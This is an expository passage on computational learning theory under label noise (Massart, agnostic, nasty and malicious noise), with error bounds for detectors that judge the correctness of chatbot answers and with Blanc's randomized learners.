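Massart noise requires more data than random flips when the answers come from many sources, such as different subject areas, and the detector has to come close to the best possible disagreement rate on each. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that with k sources this can require an extra k√d/ε examples, up to a constant. Checking a detector takes more examples under Massart noise because the best possible rate on each source is unknown, whereas it is known under random flips at a known rate.

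### Linear detectors and the 2019 algorithm

How long it takes to find a good detector is a separate question. Researchers have studied it mostly for linear threshold detectors, also called halfspaces. Such a detector multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight, adds up the results and returns "incorrect" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The lists of warning features in the running example are a simple case, with a weight of 1 for each listed feature, 0 for the others and a threshold of one half.

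Fast algorithms for linear detectors have existed since the 1990s for random flips, and they get arbitrarily close to the best possible error. But until 2019, no one knew a fast algorithm for Massart noise that was guaranteed to disagree with at most 49% of the labels, even when the cap η on the flip rate was 1%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm with a disagreement rate of at most η + ε for any distribution of answers.

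That figure measures disagreement with the noisy labels. The guarantee for disagreement with the true status of the answers is 2η + ε, because the labels can be wrong at a rate of up to η. In the running example, the theorem therefore guarantees a lower error rate than a constant verdict only if the cap is below 2.5%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the usual shortcut, minimising a convex loss, fails under Massart noise: no convex loss, minimised once over all the answers, guarantees a linear detector even slightly better than guessing. This holds even with a margin, meaning that no answer lies close to the boundary between the two verdicts. With random flips the learner can work out in advance how the noise changes the expected loss, but with Massart noise the change depends on the unknown η(x).

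Their algorithm minimises a convex loss anyway but relies on only part of the result. The loss depends on an answer's distance from the detector's boundary. A verdict that disagrees with the label costs 1 − λ times this distance, and a verdict that agrees earns a credit of λ times the distance, with λ close to η. Averaged over the noise, each answer contributes

(probability of disagreement − λ) × distance from the boundary.

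If λ is at least η, the perfect detector's total is zero or negative, because it disagrees with the label on each answer with probability η(x). The smallest total any detector achieves must then also be zero or negative. The detector that achieves it can still be wrong about most answers. With λ = 0.4, a right verdict on a cleanly labelled answer at distance 1 contributes −0.4, which outweighs six wrong verdicts on cleanly labelled answers at distance 0.1, at 0.06 each. But the total couldn't be that low if the detector also did badly far from the boundary, so there must be some distance beyond which it disagrees with at most about a fraction η of the labels.

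The algorithm estimates this distance from the data, keeps the verdicts on answers beyond it, and repeats the process on the remaining answers. This produces a list of linear detectors, each of which handles answers the earlier ones left undecided. Researchers later found a fast algorithm that achieves the same guarantee with a single linear detector.

### A case with very few wrong labels

Suppose that 1% of answers are hard and their labels flip 40% of the time, while all other labels are right. About 40 of every 10,000 labels are then wrong, so the perfect detector disagrees with 0.4% of the labels. Given enough data, ERM gets as close to this rate as desired. The cap is 40% because it depends on the highest flip rate, so the efficient algorithm is only guaranteed to disagree with at most about 40% of the labels, a hundred times the optimum.

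If errors are as common among the hard answers as among the easy ones, a detector that always returns "correct" disagrees with about 536 of the 10,000 labels, or 5.4%. The 40% guarantee is useless by comparison. It would be slightly more useful if half the answers were incorrect, because a detector that always returned the same verdict would then be wrong half the time.

On a particular data set, the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. Researchers wanted to know whether any fast algorithm could have a guarantee closer to OPT.

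### Evidence that the guarantee can't be improved

Kearns's correction for random flips doesn't work under Massart noise, because the learner doesn't know how many flips to expect among the answers with a given feature.

*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee a disagreement rate below some constant fraction of η, even if OPT is close to zero. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised this limit to η itself, which matches the 2019 algorithm's guarantee. The 2022 result holds even if every flip probability is either 0 or η and the vast majority of labels never flip, as in the case above.

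In the hard examples, a fraction η of the labels are "incorrect", so a detector that always answers "correct" disagrees with exactly that fraction. The answers with each label look like a Gaussian cloud (a many-dimensional bell curve) in every direction except one, which is hidden from the learner. Along that direction the two groups occupy different intervals, arranged so that the groups' averages, variances and many higher moments agree almost exactly. A query that isn't closely aligned with the hidden direction gets nearly the same result for both groups. A linear detector can separate the two sets of intervals if products of the original features are included as features.

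These examples are relevant to rare errors. With a cap of 5%, the base rate is about 5% and almost no labels are wrong, yet an efficient query-based algorithm can't guarantee anything better than always returning "correct".

Statistical queries cover most but not all known learning algorithms. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the limit to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that a problem called learning with errors is hard. In that problem, a solver receives many linear equations in modular arithmetic, each with a small error, and has to tell whether they share a hidden solution or are random. Many encryption schemes depend on its difficulty. The proof turns the equations into labelled examples. If there is a hidden solution, the labels follow a linear detector with a little Massart noise; if there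 isn't, they are almost unrelated to the examples. A fast learner with a disagreement rate well below η could be used to tell which case holds, which would solve the problem. The proof rules out only improvements by more than a constant factor, so it leaves open whether a non-query algorithm could guarantee, say, half of η.

These lower bounds all apply to detectors with many features. Nasser and Tiegel note that the problem is easy when OPT is around log(M)/M or lower, where M is the number of features, because some large batches of labels then contain no flips. In the case above, a batch of 1,000 labels has no flips about 1.8% of the time. With 20 features, a learner can fit a detector to each of many batches and keep the one that agrees best with a large fresh sample. With 2,000 features, a batch with the same number of labels per feature has 100,000 labels, and the chance of no flips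 is about e^(−400).

### Assumptions that close the gap

Fast algorithms can get close to OPT if the answers' features follow a well-behaved distribution. The earliest such results assumed that the feature vectors were spread uniformly over a sphere, and *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) covers a broader family of distributions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe these polynomial-time results as applying to boundaries that pass through the origin. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution centred at the origin, such a boundary would mark half of all answers "incorrect", so a 5% base rate of incorrect answers requires a boundary that does not pass through the origin.

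*Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) allows off-centre boundaries, but Nasser and Tiegel describe its running time as quasipolynomial, somewhat slower than polynomial. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) removes the need to take the Gaussian assumption on trust. Its algorithm first tests the examples and, only if they pass, returns a detector whose disagreement rate is close to OPT. But it needs many examples, because their number is the number of features raised to a power that grows steeply as the cap approaches one half. Neither result would help with the yes-or-no features of the running example, which are far from Gaussian.

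An assumption about the noise can also make learning possible. Menon and colleagues consider labellers who make the most mistakes on the most ambiguous answers. If the chance that an answer is incorrect rises smoothly with a weighted sum of its features, an algorithm called the Isotron learns efficiently from such labels. The noisy probabilities then rank the answers in the same order as the clean ones, so a developer can send the most suspicious answers to a human reviewer without knowing any flip rates.

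A margin, by contrast, only reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of η + ε. In January 2025, *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* both improved on the earlier requirement of about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples, where γ is the margin. The second paper's subtitle, "Massart is No Harder than Random", refers to the number of examples needed to reach η + ε, not to reaching OPT.

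As of June 2026, η + ε was still the best that efficient algorithms could guarantee without further assumptions, according to Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. They study data that change a little at every step, as might happen when developers keep updating the model that writes the answers. If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step, their algorithm's disagreement rate is about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ. With unlimited computing time, the rate would exceed OPT by only about Δ^(1/2)/γ. For Δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, these drift terms are 1%/γ and 0.1%/γ. They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid the larger drift term, even if the flips are purely random.

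Repeated labelling lowers the cap on the flip rate. If the labels for an answer flip independently, their majority vote is right more often than a single label, even on the hardest answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 labels per answer lower a cap of 40% to 1%, so the 2019 algorithm guarantees a true error of about 2%. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses majority votes to extend its search method to Massart noise, with a number of labels proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². For ERM it was usually better to spend the money on new answers, but here repeated labels reduce the part of the error that more answers would not reduce. The vote helps less if reviewers tend to make mistakes at the same step.

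### Answers that are close to a coin toss

The flip probability may come arbitrarily close to one half on ambiguous answers, so no cap below one half holds. Tsybakov's condition allows this as long as such answers are rare. For every t between 0 and one half, it requires the share of answers with a flip probability of at least 1/2 − t to be at most A·t^κ, where A and κ are positive constants. If A and κ are both 1, at most 10% of answers may have a flip probability of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% may have 0.49 or more.

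ERM still has no error floor if H contains a perfect detector, but it needs more data. The number of examples required to get within ε of OPT grows as 1/ε^((2+κ)/(1+κ)), up to logarithmic factors, which is 1/ε^1.5 for κ = 1. True error also falls more slowly than excess disagreement, because a wrong verdict on an answer whose flip probability is near one half hardly affects the disagreement rate. If A = κ = 1, at most 0.7% of answers have flip probabilities within 0.007 of one half, and a detector within 0.01 percentage points of OPT may be wrong about all of them. A wrong verdict on any other answer adds at least 0.014 to the chance of disagreement on that answer, so the detector can be wrong about at most another 0.7%. Its true error could therefore be as high as 1.4%.

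The cap in the η + ε guarantee is now effectively one half for fast algorithms. Nasser and Tiegel show that efficient query-based algorithms for linear detectors can't guarantee a disagreement rate even slightly better than random guessing under Tsybakov's condition. The algorithms that do better assume a particular family of feature distributions, such as log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian.

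## An adversary who chooses which labels to flip

In the models so far, chance limits which labels can be wrong. Adversarial label noise removes that limit. An adversary may flip up to a fraction η of the labels and may concentrate all the flips on one kind of answer, but may not change the answers themselves. This model covers the checker that rejects every correct decimal, which no Massart cap allows. If correct decimals make up 3% of the answers, the checker counts as an adversary with η = 3%. The checker need not intend harm, because a guarantee against the worst possible adversary also holds for every labeller who is wrong at most a fraction η of the time.

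### Two versions of the adversary

Under agnostic noise, the adversary chooses a labelling rule before the sample is drawn. The rule may be randomized, and it is wrong on at most a fraction η of answers. The learner then receives random answers labelled by this rule. Flawed grading instructions written before the first answer arrives are an example of such a rule.

Under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the whole sample with its correct labels and then decides which labels to flip. The number of flips is random, with an average of η times the sample size. This adversary resembles someone with write access to a finished data set.

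The second adversary can do anything the first can, so a guarantee against it also covers agnostic noise. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) cites a partial converse that Blanc and Valiant proved in 2025. A learner that handles agnostic noise can be turned into one that handles nasty classification noise, with a polynomial increase in sample size and running time. The smallest achievable error is the same for both kinds of noise.

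### Why ERM loses at most twice the noise rate

Suppose H contains the perfect detector. It disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels, and ERM returns a detector that disagrees with no more labels than that. Consider an answer on which these two detectors give different verdicts. Only two labels are possible, so whichever label the answer has contradicts exactly one of the detectors. The share of answers on which they differ is therefore at most the sum of their disagreement rates:

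err ≤ η + η = 2η.

With η = 2%, the adversary flips about 200 of 10,000 labels. The detector that ERM selects disagrees with at most 200 labels, so it differs from the perfect detector on at most 400 answers.

This argument does not account for sampling error. For a finite class under agnostic noise, the true error falls below 2η + ε with 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² labels, a count that matches Angluin and Laird's formula with the noise factor removed. For the million detectors in the running example and ε = 0.01, that is 351,000 labels for any η. Adversarial flips create an error floor without changing the number of labels needed, whereas random flips only increase that number. If the best detector in H has a true error of e, the same reasoning gives a limit of e + 2η.

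ERM does worst when the labeller is inconsistent. The checker that rejects every correct decimal is consistent, so ERM copies it and has a true error of only η. An adversary could nearly double that error by picking a group of correct answers almost twice as large as the set of correct decimals and marking slightly more than half of it "incorrect". ERM then follows the majority label and rejects the whole group, including the answers that were labelled correctly.

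Diochnos gives an example in which ERM fails in this way. Each detector in his class looks only at how many features an answer has, so it gives the same verdict to all answers with the same count. For each count, ERM picks the majority label. An adversary whose budget is slightly more than ε/2 picks counts that together cover at least a fraction ε of the answers and flips just over half of the labels at each of them. ERM then gives the wrong verdict at all of those counts, so its true error is at least ε.

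With 20 features, each independently present half the time, about 5.2% of answers have exactly five or six features. An adversary who flips just over half of those answers' labels changes about 2.6% of all labels and, with a large enough sample, gives ERM a true error of at least 5.2%. Under Massart noise, ERM reaches any target error even if 40% of the labels flip.

### Why no fixed verdict does better

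Other algorithms can't improve on 2η in general if they must return a deterministic detector, which always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved this in *PAC learning with nasty noise* (2002), using two possible truths that produce identical data.

Suppose that 4% of the answers are copies of one sentence, a stock reply that a model gives to many versions of the same question. Two detectors in H differ only on this sentence, which one labels "correct" and the other "incorrect". The adversary can flip η = 2% of the labels. In a sample of 10,000 answers, it flips the labels on about 200 of the 400 copies, so that about half the copies are labeled "correct" and half "incorrect". The flipped labels are the "correct" ones if the sentence is incorrect, and the "incorrect" ones if it is correct. The learner sees the same data in both cases.

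A deterministic detector must give all the copies the same verdict. Whichever verdict it gives, the correct one could be the opposite, which would make it wrong about every copy and give it a true error of 4%, or 2η. More labels don't help, because the copies' labels stay evenly split. Massart noise rules out this attack because it keeps every answer's flip probability below one half.

### Halving the loss with a randomized hypothesis

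A randomized hypothesis outputs a probability that an answer is incorrect, then marks the answer incorrect with that probability. If it gives the stock reply a probability of one half, it misjudges half the copies on average, whether the reply is actually correct or incorrect. Its expected true error is 2%, or η instead of 2η.

If the detector returns "incorrect" with probability q, its expected error is 4% × (1 − q) when the sentence is incorrect and 4% × q when it is correct. These add up to 4%, so the larger is at least 2% whatever q is. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below η against this adversary.

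A single repeated sentence is easy because the learner can copy the observed split of labels. Choosing good probabilities for answers it has never seen is harder. Blanc solved this problem for every class of finite VC dimension, with a learner whose true error under nasty classification noise is at most η + ε. He also improved the best known error rates against adversaries who can change the examples.

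Randomizing improves only the worst case. On the stock reply, ERM makes either no mistakes or 400, while the randomized detector makes about 200 whichever verdict is right, and it has no more information than ERM about which one that is. Blanc argues that probabilities are more informative than verdicts alone, as in weather forecasts. A developer could use them by sending answers with a probability near one half to a human reviewer.

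### Multiaccuracy

Blanc's guarantee follows from a test that a learner can run without knowing which labels are wrong. Take the randomized detector's verdicts on the training answers and treat them as a second set of labels. The detector passes if no candidate in H disagrees with these verdicts noticeably more often than it disagrees with the labeller's labels. In symbols, for every c in H,

P(verdict ≠ c(x)) ≤ P(label ≠ c(x)) + ε.

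One of the candidates is the perfect detector, which disagrees with the labels at a rate of at most η. If the randomized detector passes, its verdicts therefore disagree with the perfect detector's at a rate of at most η + ε, and this rate is by definition the randomized detector's true error. The learner doesn't need to know which candidate is perfect, because the inequality holds for all of them.

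ERM can fail this test. In the stock-reply example, if ERM returns "correct", the candidate that returns "incorrect" disagrees with 4% of ERM's verdicts but only 2% of the labels. A detector that instead returns a probability of one half passes, because both rates are then 2%.

Blanc proved that passing the test is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is close to the observed average in each of many, possibly overlapping, groups. For example, if the labeller marked as incorrect 30% of the answers that cite a date, the predicted probabilities that those answers are incorrect should average about 30%. The match may be looser for small groups because they contain few examples. In Blanc's theorem, the candidate detectors in H serve as the groups.

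Multiaccuracy doesn't correct the labels. If a checker wrongly rejects every correct decimal, a multiaccurate detector that can recognise decimals will give them a high probability of being incorrect. The resulting loss is at most η, but no algorithm can avoid it using these labels alone.

### How the learner works

Blanc's algorithm builds the detector in rounds, using ERM as a subroutine. It keeps a mixture of detectors from H, and the mixture initially contains one arbitrary detector. To judge an answer, it draws several detectors at random from the mixture and takes a majority vote.

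In each round, the learner searches for the candidate that most clearly violates the test. In the simplest version, it weights each training answer in proportion to the chance that the current vote contradicts the answer's label, then runs ERM on the weighted sample. If the candidate that ERM finds satisfies the test, the learner stops. Otherwise, it adds that candidate to the mixture and starts another round. The number of rounds, the number of calls to ERM, and the number of detectors in each vote are all proportional to 1/ε².

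Blanc shows that the vote can't be replaced by choosing one member of H at random for each verdict, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are 20 equally common answers, exactly one of which is incorrect, and H contains the 20 detectors that each flag a different one. An adversary with η = 5% labels everything "correct". A detector chosen at random from H flags a correct answer 95% of the time, and then it makes two mistakes out of 20, a false alarm and a missed error. The expected error is 9.5%, almost 2η. A majority vote of three different members flags nothing, since each answer gets at most one vote, and its error is 5%.

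To reach η + ε, the learner needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 billion, ignoring the logarithms and the constant. Weakening the guarantee slightly, to a true error of (1 + α)η + ε, reduces the number to d/(ε(α + ε)³), where α is extra slack, not the false-alarm label rate. With α = 0.1, the learner needs about 1.5 million labels, and the number of ERM calls falls from about 10,000 to about 900, again ignoring constants. At η = 3%, the guarantee is then 4.3% instead of 4%, compared with 7% for ERM with the same ε.

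### When a deterministic detector can match it

The lower bound of 2η depends on an answer that occurs often. If no answer does, a developer can turn a randomized detector into a deterministic one by drawing a verdict for each possible answer once and keeping it. Among answers for which the randomized detector chooses either verdict with probability one half, about half then get each verdict, and the mistakes average out over many different answers. Blanc proves that this adds at most √(p_max ln(1/δ)) to the true error, up to a constant, where p_max is the probability of the most common answer. Ignoring the constant, with δ = 0.05, this is about 0.17 percentage points if p_max is one in a million, and about 1.7 points if it is one in ten thousand, which is a large part of a 5% bar. The developer doesn't have to store all the verdicts, because a short formula can compute each one from the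 answer and a fixed random seed.

In the running example, many different answers have the same values for all 20 yes-or-no features. If the fixed verdict depends only on those features, a common combination of values has the same effect as a repeated sentence. The verdict should therefore depend on the full text, so that two answers with identical features can receive different verdicts.

In Diochnos's small-budget example, no answer is frequent when the number of features is large. With 20 features, each combination has a probability of about one in a million. ERM still has a true error of about 2η, because every detector in the class must treat all answers with the same number of features alike. Blanc's method would produce a deterministic detector from outside the class with an error close to η on the same data.

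Blanc notes that there is little reason not to memorise the labels of answers that really are frequent. If those labels are split 50–50, memorising them doesn't show which label is right, but a careful expert review of the stock reply would settle the label for 4% of the answers at once.

### Error against the truth and error against the labels

Some work on agnostic learning measures a detector against the corrupted labels instead of the true status of the answers. By that measure, ERM's disagreement rate approaches the lowest in H, which is at most η. Blanc points out that this is already optimal, so randomness cannot improve it.

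Disagreement with the labels and true error can differ by η in either direction. In the stock-reply example, ERM disagrees with 2% of the labels whichever verdict it picks, but its true error is either 0 or 4%. Its measured error on a test set from the same labeller would be 2% in both cases. A developer who reads that "the optimal agnostic error is η" therefore needs to check which error is meant, because ERM achieves η when error is measured against the labels, but its true error can be 2η.

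### Noise rate against base rate

When 5% of answers are incorrect, a detector that always returns "correct" makes 500 mistakes in 10,000. The table compares this figure with the two guarantees, assuming unlimited data. The theorems don't involve a base rate, so the last column is deduced from them.

| η | Labels flipped | ERM: mistakes up to | Randomized hypothesis: mistakes up to | Guarantee better than "always correct" |
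|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 100 | both |
| 2.5% | 250 | 500 | 250 | randomized only |
| 4% | 400 | 800 | 400 | randomized only |
| 5% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | neither |

The 2η bound guarantees a lower error rate than always returning "correct" only if η is below 2.5%. At that rate, the adversary can relabel 250 of the 500 incorrect answers as "correct". The perfect detector and the detector that always returns "correct" then each disagree with 250 labels. One more flip makes ERM select the constant detector.

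The limit for the randomized hypothesis is 5%. At η = 5%, the adversary can relabel every incorrect answer as "correct". Every answer in the learner's data set is then labeled "correct", so no method can recover from the labels which answers were wrong.

The tolerable noise rate rises with the base rate. If 29% of answers are incorrect, as in one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list, ERM's guarantee is useful up to η = 14.5%. If half are incorrect, it is useful up to 25%.

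Many labellers cannot meet these limits when errors are rare. The language-model judge from the running example mislabels 8.1% of the answers. If its false alarms fall at random on correct answers, plain ERM still finds the perfect detector. But if nothing is known about where they fall, the guaranteed error is at most 16.2% for ERM and 8.1% for the randomized hypothesis, both worse than a constant verdict. So when errors are rare, most of the benefit of a noisy labeller depends on some assumption about its mistakes.

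An expert audit of a random sample can show whether η is small enough, which the noisy labels can't. The audit measures η more precisely than it measures the missed-error rate β, because every audited label contributes to the estimate of η. If experts find 25 wrong labels among 1,000, the estimate of η is 2.5%, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

### When ERM takes too long

Both guarantees assume that the learner can carry out ERM. Angluin and Laird proved that this is NP-hard for conjunctions, and therefore for lists of warning features. Their proof, which Diochnos sets out in full, turns a known hard problem called vertex cover into a set of labelled answers. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

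A sample of 24 labelled answers can be built from a square. Each corner becomes a warning feature and also an answer with only that feature, labelled "correct". Each side becomes five identical answers with the features of its two corners, labelled "incorrect". Listing a feature causes one disagreement, because the detector then flags the "correct" answer that has only that feature. Listing neither of a side's features causes five, more than listing all four features would. The best list therefore names as few corners as possible while touching every side. Two opposite corners are enough, so the minimum is two disagreements. A fast way to find the best list for every sample would also solve vertex cover quickly for every network.

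Under random flips, a learner can avoid ERM by testing the warning features one at a time, but an adversary can defeat that method by concentrating its flips on a single feature. If 2% of answers have a certain warning feature, the adversary can make it look harmless by flipping just over half of those answers' labels, or about 1% of all labels. Diochnos cites a proof that learning conjunctions from adversarial labels is NP-hard even if the learner may return any linear threshold detector, which is a more flexible class than conjunctions.

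*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows how to convert any fast algorithm that needs m clean examples into one that tolerates a noise rate of order log(m)/m, or of order ε if that is smaller. If the adversary can only flip labels, we can achieve this rate by training a detector on each of many small random batches and keeping the one that disagrees least with the whole sample. The same search works under Massart noise when flips are rare enough. When η = ln(m)/m, a random batch of m labels from a much larger sample contains no flips with probability about 1/m, so a few times m batches probably include a clean one. The selected detector then has a true error of about 2η plus a small term. For m = 1,686, the number of clean labels needed in the running example, the rate is about 0.44%.

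### Localization for linear detectors

Better rates are possible for linear detectors if the features have an isotropic log-concave distribution. This means that they are centred at zero, uncorrelated and equally spread, and that the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian. For such features, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches a true error of ε as long as η is below Cε, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of features, so the true error is at most a constant multiple of η.

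The usual shortcut is to minimise the hinge loss, a convex penalty equal to max(0, 1 − s/τ), where s is the answer's distance from the boundary, negative if the verdict contradicts the label, and τ sets the scale. With τ = 1, an answer on the boundary has a penalty of 1, but a wrongly labelled answer at distance 9 on the correct side has a penalty of 10. A few wrong labels far from the boundary can therefore outweigh many correct ones near it. According to Awasthi and colleagues, a single minimisation of this loss tolerates a noise rate of order ε²/√M, where M is the number of features. For ε = 4% and 100 features, that is about 0.016%, ignoring the constant factor.

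Localization limits the damage by working in stages:

1. The learner starts a stage with a linear detector that is already roughly right and considers only detectors close to it.
2. It keeps the training answers in a narrow band around the current boundary. Outside the band, the detectors still under consideration hardly differ, so labels there have little left to contribute.
3. It minimises the hinge loss inside the band, with τ reduced to suit the band's width. No answer in the band is far from the boundary, so no single wrong label can dominate the total.
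4. It moves to the new detector, narrows the band and repeats.

Each stage needs only a moderate error rate inside the band. If the band holds 4% of the answers and the detector is wrong on a tenth of them, those mistakes add 0.4 percentage points to the true error.

The shrinking band also explains why the method can't reduce its error far below η. An adversary can put all its flips inside the band. With η = 0.5%, up to 5% of the labels can be wrong in a band that holds a tenth of the answers, and up to half in a band that holds a hundredth. The learner has to stop narrowing the band before too many of the labels inside it are wrong, and its error at that point is proportional to η.

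In 2009, Klivans and colleagues gave the best earlier polynomial-time result for these distributions, tolerating a noise rate of order ε³/log(1/ε). For a target error of 4%, that allows about one wrong label in 50,000, again leaving out the constant. For a uniform distribution, Kalai and colleagues had shown in 2005 how to reach an error rate within any chosen margin of η, but the running time grows faster than exponentially as the margin shrinks.

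Localization can also save labelling work, because the learner can collect unlabelled answers and ask reviewers to label only those in the current band. The number of labels then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), so halving the target error adds relatively few. But the theorem, like the earliest results for Massart noise, covers only boundaries that pass through the origin, which don't fit a 5% base rate if the features are Gaussian.

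## An adversary who can also change the examples

Many developers collect verdicts from users as well as from hired reviewers. Suppose a developer publishes a form where anyone can submit a chatbot's answer and mark it "correct" or "incorrect". An outsider who wants to mislead the detector can invent answers as well as mislabel real ones, and can submit the same answer 500 times.

Valiant proposed the first model of such an adversary, malicious noise, in 1985. The adversary controls each training example with probability η, independently of the others, and may replace it with any answer and any label. It may know the true rule and all the earlier examples, but it can't choose which honest examples to replace. On the feedback form, this corresponds to outsiders who can submit fake reports but can't change or delete anyone else's. If 500 fakes arrive among 10,000 honest reports, η is 500/10,500,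 or about 4.8%, and the honest reports are still a fair sample.

Bshouty and colleagues introduced nasty noise in 2002. As under nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and picks about a fraction η of it to corrupt, but it can now replace the answers as well as the labels. On the form, this adversary would be an outsider who can read every report, get selected ones deleted by flagging them as spam, and submit fakes in their place. Such an outsider could remove every honest report about one kind of error.

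Diochnos uses "noise" only when the corrupted examples are selected at random, and "poisoning" when an adversary selects them within a budget. By these definitions, nasty noise is closer to poisoning.

### Two truths that produce the same data

In 1993, Kearns and Li proved a limit on how much malicious noise any learner can tolerate. Their technique, the method of induced distributions, resembles the stock-reply argument for flipped labels, except that the adversary adds wrong labels instead of changing correct ones.

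Suppose that two detectors in H differ only on one stock reply, which makes up a share w of the honest answers. Whenever the adversary gets an example, it submits the stock reply with the wrong label. Copies with the right label then make up (1 − η)w of the data, and copies with the wrong label make up η. The two are equal when

w = η/(1 − η).

Suppose a stock reply accounts for 5% of 10,000 honest reports. An adversary can hide whether the reply is correct by adding 500 fake copies with the opposite label. The learner then sees 1,000 copies, half labelled "correct" and half "incorrect", whether or not the reply is actually correct. The rest of the data is also the same in both cases, so an algorithm is equally likely to call the reply correct in either one, and it can't be right more than half the time in both. Collecting more reports doesn't help if the share of fakes stays the same.

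Solving for η gives the tolerable rate. To guarantee a true error below ε, a learner that returns a deterministic detector needs

η < ε/(1 + ε).

The limit is 4.8% for a 5% error goal and 0.99% for a 1% goal. When labels are flipped at random, a learner can reach either goal with 40% of them wrong. An adversary who controls more examples than the limit can make the surplus ones honest and use the same attack with the rest.

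As Diochnos explains, the proof only requires the class H to contain two detectors that agree on one answer and differ on another. In the running example, the detector with an empty list of warning features and the detector that lists only feature 7 agree on an answer with no features and differ on an answer with feature 7 alone. The limit therefore also applies to any simpler class of detectors that contains such a pair.

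### How much ERM loses

ERM reaches this limit, given enough data. The perfect detector disagrees only with fakes. If there are 500 fakes, ERM therefore returns a detector that disagrees with at most 500 reports. Even if all 500 are honest, its error rate on the 10,000 honest reports is 5%. Because those reports are a fair sample, the true error is about the same. In general, the true error is at most η/(1 − η), the number of fake reports divided by the number of honest ones.

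The search doesn't have to be exact. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li showed that any procedure that finds a nearly consistent detector in a finite class is enough, as long as the noise rate is at most a constant multiple of ε. Valiant's fast algorithms for conjunctions and a related family of logical formulas tolerated only quite low noise rates.

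Although a malicious adversary can invent answers, it does less damage to ERM than the label-flipping adversary, which can cause an error of 2η. Each flip removes a right label and adds a wrong one, so 250 flips would balance the labels on 500 copies of the stock reply, whereas an adversary who can only add reports would need to add 500. The label-flipping adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt, while the malicious adversary's are selected at random.

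A nasty adversary has both powers. If it replaces 500 of 10,000 examples, the detector that ERM selects may be wrong about 500 of the remaining original examples and all 500 that were removed. That is 1,000 mistakes on the original sample, an error rate of 2η. No deterministic detector can do better in general, because the 2η limit for flipped labels also applies to a more powerful adversary.

### Randomized detectors

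A detector that outputs probabilities can make fewer mistakes under malicious noise, as it can with flipped labels. On the stock reply above, it can return "incorrect" half the time, making 250 mistakes per 10,000 honest answers instead of a possible 500.

According to Blanc, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η), and that a learner can approach this bound if it has more examples than there are possible answers. With 20 yes-or-no features, that requires over a million examples, and with 200 features it is infeasible. For realistic sample sizes, proportional to the VC dimension d, they could only reduce the deterministic error to 6/7 of its value. At η = 10%, this lowers the error from 11.1% to 9.5%, compared with the lower bound of 5.6%. Their method also required a hard combinatorial search that would be impractical even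 with a fast ERM program.

Blanc closed the gap in April 2026. His learner reaches an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) + ε using a number of examples proportional to d/ε² and about 1/ε calls to ERM. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is 200,000 examples and 100 calls, ignoring constants. He also settled the question for nasty noise, where the best possible error depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of clean answers.

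The table gives the best guarantees with unlimited data. The last two columns, which follow from the formulas, show the noise rate below which each guarantee beats a detector that always returns "correct" in the running example.

| Adversary | Error at η = 10%, deterministic | Error at η = 10%, randomized | Useful below, deterministic | Useful below, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11.1% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
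| Nasty, distribution unknown | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Nasty, distribution known | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

The developer of the feedback form can therefore turn a nasty adversary into a malicious one by preventing outsiders from deleting or editing reports. At η = 10%, this lowers the guaranteed error for a randomized detector from 15% to 5.6%. Limiting how many reports one person can submit also helps, because η is the share of fake reports, and one person with a script can produce thousands.

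All these figures are averages over answers, so a detector with a 5% error rate may still always misjudge the one answer an attacker cares about.

### How the malicious-noise learner works

Blanc's proof has three steps. It begins with a test that a detector can pass only if it is accurate on the uncorrupted examples, even though the learner isn't told which ones those are.

**A linear loss.** Each candidate c in H divides the training examples into those whose label it agrees with and those whose label it contradicts. The detector passes for c if its expected number of mistakes on the first group is at most half the size of the second, and it has to pass for every c in H. H includes the perfect detector, which contradicts only fakes. With 500 fakes, a detector that passes therefore makes at most 250 expected mistakes on the examples the perfect detector agrees with. These include all 10,000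 honest examples, so the error rate on honest examples is at most 2.5%, or ½ · η/(1 − η).

For the stock reply, a probability of one half exactly meets the requirement. Each of the two rival candidates contradicts 500 copies and agrees with the other 500, and the detector is expected to make 250 mistakes on the copies that candidate agrees with. A fixed verdict fails because it makes 500 mistakes on the copies that one of the candidates agrees with.

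Blanc expresses the test as a loss that equals, up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes on the first group minus half the size of the second group. This loss is linear in the detector's probabilities.

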